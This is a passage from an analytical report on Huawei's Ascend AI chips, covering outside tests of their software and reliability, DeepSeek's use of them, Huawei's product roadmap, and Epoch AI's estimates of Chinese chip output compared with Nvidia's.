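Even the chip count is uncertain, because Li and colleagues count processors with 64 gigabytes of memory each, and a complete 910C contains two of them. Their separate stability test on "128 Ascend 910C NPUs" therefore probably used 64 complete chips, and the thousand chips in the city's announcement may be about 500 complete ones.

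### What outsiders found

The most independent evidence is narrower. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compared the 910B with the original 910 using Huawei's technical documents. On paper, the peak speed of the fastest version rose from 320 to 400 teraflops. (Gao's figure of 256 teraflops for Cloud Brain II's chips is lower because Huawei sold the 910 in several versions.) Half of the 80-teraflop gain came from a higher clock speed, and a quarter came from adding a vector unit, which handles work other than large matrix multiplications, to each core. The last quarter came from Huawei including the vector units in the 910B's peak speed after leaving them out of the 910's. Counted the same way, the 910 would have reached 340 teraflops.

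The 910B also had only 20 to 25 active cores, compared with 30 to 32 before. CSET suspected that SMIC either produced too many defective cores or had so little capacity that Huawei wanted smaller chips. CSET also inferred from documents that Huawei had cut the 910C back to match the 910B, but the 910C now in use has two dies and is about twice as fast as the 910B.

In *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference*, Yu (2026), a researcher at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, describes trying to use Huawei's chips for two practical jobs on one machine with 16 Ascend 910 devices. The first job used DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the smaller counterpart of V4-Pro, to grade other models' answers. The second ran a version of V4-Flash that could also read images. Yu used vLLM, a popular open-source program for serving models, with Huawei's Ascend plug-in.

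Yu had to write twelve patches to the plug-in before both jobs worked. Some of the bugs caused crashes, often only when the first real request arrived after a seemingly normal start-up. Another was worse because it corrupted the output silently. When the model was split into two pipeline stages, the software merged data that it should have kept separate. Yu also turned off several features meant to increase speed because they gave errors or clashed with the image input.

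Under sustained load, the chips sometimes stopped with memory-address faults that Yu could not trace. A separate program checked the service every 30 seconds and restarted it after a crash. Total throughput peaked with about four simultaneous streams of requests. With six, the queue filled and each stream ran at about a fifth of its earlier speed.

Both jobs eventually worked. The image model scored 57.8% on MMMU, a test of questions about pictures, in line with the reference version. Yu concludes that the hardware is capable and that the main difficulty in using it is the engineering time required. The study has no comparison with a matching Nvidia machine, covers one version of the software and uses deliberately difficult models, so it can't show how much slower Ascend is. But it is the best account of what a user without Huawei engineers on hand might face.

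Other companies' chips have had some of these troubles too. Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026), of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, tracked in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* how well several companies' chips ran V4-Pro after its release. AMD's software at first produced only one or two tokens per second for each user, then improved more than a hundredfold in a month. One of Nvidia's own serving programs gave corrupted output for over a week, and SemiAnalysis had to write the fix. The three researchers report that only Nvidia's CUDA and Huawei's CANN supported the model properly on the first day, but for Huawei they relied on its documentation and on a recording of a run on the Ascend 950DT that they credit partly to the company.

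In October SemiAnalysis published *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026), which includes its own measurements of a 950PR, the cheaper of the two main versions of the Ascend 950. One test timed how long the chip's cores took to fetch small pieces of data. The delay was about 134 nanoseconds with up to 18 blocks of work running at once and 182 with 56. It jumped to 391 with 64 blocks, because the chip has 56 vector cores and the extra blocks had to wait for a free one. In similar tests, the cores fell into two groups, one for each die.

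Shan and Patel also found that the 950 comes in many versions, with different numbers of cores and amounts of memory. They think only some of the dies and memory stacks meet the full specification, so Huawei pairs weaker memory with weaker processors. Timings like these show how a chip is built and where it will slow down, but they can't be used to calculate how fast a training run will go.

### DeepSeek's failed training runs and its later service

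Press reports in August 2025, summarised by Tom's Hardware, said DeepSeek could not complete a single successful training run for its planned R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, even with Huawei engineers on site. The reports attributed the failures to unstable performance, slow links between chips and gaps in Huawei's CANN software. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Ascend for inference.

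The reports of these problems and Huawei's account of Pangu Ultra four months earlier could both be true, though they are hard to reconcile. Huawei's engineers knew the chips well and could design a model around them, while DeepSeek was bringing its own designs and presumably wanted to keep to a schedule. The press reports relied on unnamed people, and DeepSeek has not published its own account.

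DeepSeek's work with Huawei has gone much better on inference. DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026 with same-day support for the Ascend 950, and Shan and colleagues report that Huawei chips have served part of DeepSeek's official service since then. Supply was a problem at first. Chow and Chen reported in *Huawei, DeepSeek strengthen China's AI self-reliance with collaboration on V4 model* that DeepSeek had warned capacity would stay limited until 950PR supernodes shipped in volume in the second half of the year.

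On 30 September DeepSeek released Ascend versions of much of its low-level software, including its routines for matrix multiplication, attention and communication between experts. The amount of work involved suggests that DeepSeek means to use Huawei's chips. Shan and Patel expect it to rely mainly on Huawei's technology by 2028, or even 2027, which implies that it did not yet do so in October 2026. Nothing DeepSeek has released shows that it has overcome the training problems of 2025. Faults disrupt training more than they disrupt a live service, because a fault in a big training run can stop thousands of chips at once, while a service can route users around a broken machine.

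### From MindSpore to PyTorch

Huawei released MindSpore as open-source software in 2020, the year after the United States put the company on the Entity List. With its own framework, Huawei would not depend on software from Meta or Google, and it could tune every layer from the model's code down to the chip. The automatic parallelism used to train PanGu-α was an example of a possible benefit of this control.

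Peng Cheng Laboratory's developer community was willing to port models to MindSpore, but nearly everyone else wrote in PyTorch, and companies with products to ship had less reason to port theirs.

Huawei has since moved to support the tools its customers already use. In Huawei's *Ascend* (2025), a conference announcement from September of that year, the head of its Ascend business promised closer work with PyTorch, vLLM and Triton, a language for writing fast routines. Huawei would publish all of CANN's routines by the end of that month and other core components in December. It also pledged 1,500 petaflops of computing power and 30,000 development boards a year for outside developers. That is more computing power than the whole of Cloud Brain II has. The next chips would support a programming style closer to the one developers already use on Nvidia's chips.

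Opening CANN lets outsiders write or repair routines that Huawei's engineers have not yet written or fixed. In one of the 2026 projects, Yu could repair Huawei's plug-in because its code was open, but had to repair it twelve times. In another, the Loop Area Institute used PyTorch with MindSpeed-LLM, the Huawei package that Peng Cheng Laboratory chose for its latest reasoning model, and replaced many of the slow routines.

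MindSpore is still in use, but Ascend can now succeed even if MindSpore doesn't overtake rival frameworks. This makes the laboratory's early work porting models to MindSpore less valuable, because most new Ascend customers are likely to arrive with PyTorch code.

### DeepSeek as the new showcase

Shan and Patel argue that Huawei has no frontier laboratory, one that builds some of the world's best models, to prove that its chips can train or run such models. DeepSeek has the models but can't buy enough computing power, so each company supplies what the other lacks. This argument somewhat understates the work of Huawei's Pangu team, whose reported training runs were very large. But the success of a supplier's own team is weak evidence for other buyers, because they can't tell how much of it depended on inside help.

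Peng Cheng Laboratory was meant to show, as an outside user, how well Huawei's chips worked. It was well suited to this in 2021, when few organisations in China could train a model of 200 billion parameters on any hardware. Its later models attracted far fewer users than DeepSeek's, and its reasoning models build on Qwen and DeepSeek. A company choosing chips in 2026 will learn more from DeepSeek's published code and live service than from another model by the laboratory. When Shenzhen showcased the 910C in June 2026, the partners used a DeepSeek model and did not involve the laboratory.

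The laboratory could still train a large model from scratch on Ascend and publish the full record, including speeds, failures and restarts, which DeepSeek has not done in public. Cloud Brain III should be big enough. As a public body with no chips to sell, the laboratory is freer than Huawei to report bad results, though outsiders would want to see the raw logs because of its long partnership with the company.

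## What production figures and forecasts say about China's self-reliance in AI chips

A training run shows that a particular set of chips works, but not how many more the factories can make. Self-reliance in AI chips could mean that Chinese companies can train a large model on their own chips, supply such chips to everyone in China who wants them, or match the computing power of the leading American companies.

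PengCheng Mind and Pangu Ultra are good evidence that Chinese companies can train a large model on chips they designed, but not that China can make the parts for those chips. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, cites a teardown that found processors from TSMC and HBM from South Korea inside the Ascend 910C. Huawei had bought about $500 million worth of TSMC wafers (the silicon discs from which chips are cut) through another company in 2024. It also stockpiled foreign HBM before the US controls took effect. Like Cloud Brain II, the 910C is therefore weak evidence of what Chinese factories can make.

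### What Chinese policy asks for

In October 2023, six government departments issued a national plan for computing infrastructure, with a target of more than 300 exaflops of capacity by 2025, 35% of it for AI. A month later, in its measures on general AI, Guangdong set a target of having the largest AI computing capacity of any province in China by 2025. Foreign chips could help meet either target.

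Chinese law requires public bodies to buy domestic goods where they can, and many tenders exclude imported equipment. Traditionally, "imported" has meant a finished product that comes in through customs, so a server assembled in China could pass even if its processor came from Taiwan. Reuters reported in November 2025 that officials had gone further and told new data centres with state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. These rules guarantee demand for Huawei's chips, but the company may still be unable to supply enough of them.

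### Huawei's roadmap and deliveries

Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, conceded again in a conference speech, *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (Xu, 2025), that mainland China "will lag behind in semiconductor manufacturing process nodes for a relatively long time". A process node is a generation of manufacturing technology, and newer ones fit more transistors into the same area. Xu's answer was to link thousands of chips into supernodes, and he promised one with 8,192 Ascend 950 chips for late 2026 and one with 15,488 Ascend 960 chips for late 2027.

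| Chip | Peak 8-bit speed | Date given in September 2025 | Position in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR, mainly for inference | 1 petaflops | early 2026 | on sale in modest numbers |
| 950DT, for training and inference | 1 petaflops | late 2026 | supernodes in testing, volume supply around the end of the year |
| 960 | 2 petaflops | late 2027 | 960DT due in early 2027, 960PR in the third quarter |
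| 970 | 4 petaflops | late 2028 | due in 2028 |
| 980 | not given | not announced | due in 2029 |

By September 2026 Huawei had deployed more than 1,000 of its 910C supernodes, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026), up from the just over 300 that Xu had counted a year earlier. If each has the full 384 chips, together they have at least 384,000, with the peak 16-bit speed of roughly 300,000 Nvidia H100s. The supernode count is Huawei's own, but it is plausible because Epoch AI estimates that the company had made about 610,000 910Cs by the end of 2025. In *华为全联接大会：昇腾960超节点正式发布*, 董 (2026) attributes the thousand deployments to the newer 950, but the published text of Huawei's keynote attributes them to the 910C.

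The status of the 950 is less clear. The keynote described 950 supernodes as already in commercial use at scale. In a press session at the same conference, Xu said that the 950DT supernodes were still in testing and that the 950PR had not reached the market in large numbers, according to a transcript that China Economic Net published. Both statements could be true if early customers have 950PR machines, but "at scale" would then refer to a fairly small number of them.

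The supernodes are also smaller than planned. The 950 machine Huawei exhibited in July had 1,024 chips, which is the maximum for that generation according to Xinhua's report on the conference, and an eighth of what Xu had promised. The 960 version will have up to 4,096. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, still refers to clusters of 15,488 chips, so Huawei may be keeping the larger designs for later.

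### Can Huawei supply the home market?

Xu told reporters that Huawei had no plans for a broad launch of Ascend abroad because supply was still far from meeting Chinese demand. He wanted Huawei's suppliers to expand faster. Liang (2026) had reported the previous month, in *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China*, that the 910C was sold out and that domestic chips could not fully replace Nvidia's H200.

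Prices support the same conclusion. According to a September Reuters report cited in *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (罗, 2026), the quoted price of a 950DT card had risen by 20% to 50% in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan (about $35,000). The 950PR had risen from about 60,000 yuan at the start of the year to over 80,000. Reuters attributed the increases to the cost of HBM. These are quotes rather than final prices, but they weaken the argument for Ascend on price. Epoch AI had assumed that the 950DT cost about $20,000, at which Nvidia's B300 offers 3.4 times as much 4-bit computing per dollar. At $35,000, the B300 offers about six times as much.

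Besides memory, China is short of advanced chipmaking capacity. The head of Huawei's consumer business said in late September that the country's advanced chip factories could not keep up with demand, and Ascend chips have to share that capacity with Huawei's phone chips. Those factories still rely on an older kind of lithography, the process that prints circuits onto silicon, while Chinese companies try to develop the newer extreme-ultraviolet machines.

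Xu also said that Ascend had probably overtaken Nvidia in China, going by the sales Huawei can count. This is quite likely. TrendForce, a market research firm, expected Chinese suppliers to take nearly 80% of the country's AI server chip market in 2026, as 李娜 reported in *华为昇腾384超节点商用超750套，950超节点“接棒”* (2026). But Nvidia could sell only small numbers of H200s in China that year, under American licences, and those sales made up less than 1% of its data-centre revenue in the quarter to July. A lead over a rival that can barely enter the market does not show that Chinese suppliers can meet demand, and Huawei itself says they cannot yet do so.

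### Epoch AI's model of Huawei's output

The most detailed public estimate of Huawei's production comes from Epoch AI, which treats memory as the bottleneck. It estimates how many chips each source of memory could support in 2026, then converts them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same computing capacity. An Ascend 950 has about half the 8-bit speed of an H100. The 910C doesn't support the same 8-bit format, so Epoch AI uses its 16-bit speed, which is about four-fifths of an H100's. Applying those ratios to each group of chips reproduces the published total.

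| Chips made in 2026 | Source of memory | Units | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | about 380,000 |
| 910C | stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 | about 340,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | about 120,000 |
| 950DT | smuggled HBM | 80,000 | about 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | about 880,000 |

Nvidia's 5.9 million chips for the year equal about 23 million H100-equivalents, so Huawei's output is a little under 4% of Nvidia's, and at most 6% within Epoch AI's range. Some of the inputs are uncertain. The 950PR figure comes from a press report of Huawei's plans. Epoch AI estimated smuggling from unusually high revenue at two distributors of Samsung memory, and it calls the result highly speculative.

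The forecast to 2028 covers what Huawei could make using only Chinese HBM, most of which comes from CXMT, the country's largest memory maker. SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT will devote 30,000 wafers a month to HBM by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Epoch AI assumes that a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished chip. It subtracts defective memory and assumes Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's output, falling to 65% by 2028 as other Chinese chip designers compete for it. It then adds the output of a smaller company, XMC, and divides the total by the memory each Ascend chip needs. The resulting forecast for 2028 is just under a million H100-equivalents, compared with nearly a hundred million for Nvidia.

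The gap is the product of two ratios:

*Nvidia's lead in computing output = lead in usable HBM × lead in computing per gigabyte of HBM*

This is 73 × 2.7, or about 197 times, in 2026 and 11 × 9, or about 99 times, in 2028. Chinese memory production grows very fast in this forecast, but most of the benefit disappears because Nvidia gets much more computing out of each gigabyte. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's next chips. SMIC's next process should increase that density by only about 20%. Huawei must therefore get most of its planned fourfold improvement between the 950 and the 970 from bigger chips or more chips per package, both of which make manufacturing harder. Epoch AI expects Ascend chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

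The finding often shortened to "1% of Nvidia with Chinese memory" counts only chips with Chinese HBM. The 950PR uses a slower kind of memory that Chinese factories already make in quantity. Together, the 950PR and the 950DTs with Chinese HBM come to about 500,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, or 2% of Nvidia's output, which is four times the HBM-only figure for that year. The 950PR is much better suited to the first stage of inference, when a model processes the prompt, than to training.

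The 2028 result depends heavily on some other assumptions. The figures below for CXMT's allocation and Nvidia's memory per chip are rough calculations from the model's inputs, and the others are Epoch AI's own results.

| Assumption for 2028 | Nvidia's lead over Huawei |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's central estimate | about 99 times |
| Huawei gets all of CXMT's HBM | about 68 times |
| Nvidia's main chip carries 512 gigabytes of memory instead of 256 | about 50 times |
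| Output measured by memory bandwidth instead of computing speed | about 32 times |
| Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM as it gets from Chinese factories | about 9 times |

Nvidia's design choices matter so much because it is also short of HBM, so it can make fewer chips if each one uses more memory. In the smuggling scenario, Huawei's output would rise to about 11% of Nvidia's, but the memory would cost more than $40 billion, and Epoch AI considers the quantity implausible. The model also assumes that HBM runs out first. If SMIC's capacity or advanced packaging runs out sooner, the forecasts are upper limits.

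Figures for Huawei's output have been wrong by a wide margin before. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) reported in July 2025 that Huawei was aiming to make 400,000 Ascend 910B and 910C chips that year. Epoch AI now thinks Huawei made 800,000 Ascend units. Another error of that size would matter to Chinese customers, but Huawei would still not be close to Nvidia.

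### Horinger, Colossus 2 and Cloud Brain III

Individual sites offer a partial check on production figures, because buildings are easier to count than chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* tracks one of China's largest data centres, a site in Inner Mongolia where Huawei owns the chips. Epoch AI used satellite images to judge which buildings were running, from signs such as spinning fans on the cooling towers, and estimated the site's power and number of chips from the cooling equipment and company statements. By August 2026 three buildings were operating, with 910B and 910C chips whose combined computing power was estimated to equal that of 81,000 Nvidia H100s. A fourth building should raise the total to 104,000 in late December.

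In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that Horinger has about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. That implies Colossus 2 has about 1.2 million H100-equivalents.

Cloud Brain III's planned 16,000 petaflops equal about 16,000 H100s, since an H100 reaches 0.989 petaflops at 16-bit precision. This is a fifth of Horinger's current capacity and a little over 1% of Colossus 2's. The part in trial operation equals about 10,000 H100s, which is enough for a public laboratory to do a lot of research. Gao predicted in 2023 that the machine would be the "world's largest", but it would be mid-sized by 2026 standards.

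### The case for judging whole systems

Huawei's defenders object that customers buy systems, and that comparing single chips leaves out the gains from good engineering. As an example, Xu said at the press session that each chip in Nvidia's 72-chip rack has 1.8 terabytes a second of bandwidth inside the rack but only 0.2 outside it, whereas Huawei's links between racks reach 0.8. The difference could matter a lot for mixture-of-experts models. 李水青 reported in *刚刚，华为昇腾960超节点提前登场* (2026) that Huawei expects its interconnect to raise utilisation in a cluster of 100,000 chips from 20% to 35%.

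That would cut Nvidia's 2026 lead from about 26 times to about 15 times if its customers made no similar gains. But Huawei said in its keynote that its own version of the claim, a 2.75-fold gain, came from a simulation, which compared supernodes of about 4,000 chips with ordinary eight-chip servers. That is a weak baseline, because many of Nvidia's customers already use 72-chip racks.

Epoch AI agrees that Huawei competes best in large systems but doubts that 8,192 chips can behave like one machine. In the 384-chip supernode, every chip can reach every other at full speed. The larger design has several layers of switches, so distant chips share links that may become congested, and Huawei hasn't published measurements of how much speed is lost. Linking chips also doesn't increase the number Huawei can make. Xu said that a cluster of 256,000 cards was being set up and tested. If those are all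 950DTs, they would take four-fifths of the 320,000 that Epoch AI thinks Huawei can make in 2026.

Sinolytics, a consultancy that specialises in China, distinguishes between announced systems and running ones. Huawei's case looks much weaker if only running systems count. Hundreds of the 384-chip supernodes are in use, but in September 2026 Huawei had yet to show the 8,192-chip machine, and the 256,000-card cluster was unfinished.

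China has an advantage in energy. Liao Heng, chief scientist of Huawei's chip subsidiary HiSilicon, said that most Chinese data centres draw on the national grid and that about 200,000 chips was a fairly conservative number for one campus. China has enough power to run inefficient chips, and it needs that power because its chips do less computing per megawatt. Horinger gets about 480 H100-equivalents from each megawatt, while Colossus 2, with about 946 megawatts, gets more than 1,200. But power doesn't currently limit Huawei, and cheap electricity doesn't increase the supply of HBM.

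Better software would make every installed chip more useful. Huawei says that outside developers now make up 61% of CANN's active contributors, and DeepSeek's code lets programmers use the same commands on Ascend and Nvidia chips. Epoch AI thinks progress could become self-reinforcing, as Chinese laboratories find faults, Huawei fixes them and more laboratories switch. But it also judges CANN to be years behind CUDA and notes that Chinese laboratories still choose Nvidia when they can get it. H100-equivalents don't account for software, so for now they probably overstate how useful Huawei's chips are.

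The argument from demand is stronger. Xu said that China couldn't accept a supplier that sells it a chip one day and refuses the next, and that weaker domestic chips were better than constant worry. Chinese chip and memory makers can invest knowing they can sell whatever they produce. Nvidia warned investors in August 2026 that its exclusion from China was helping competitors win customers and developers.

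This advantage will take years to affect output. In an optimistic scenario for 2030, Epoch AI assumes that China makes 18 times as much HBM as at the end of 2026, measured in wafers. Huawei would then produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year. That could meet much of Chinese demand, depending on how fast it grows, but it is only 12% to 18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.
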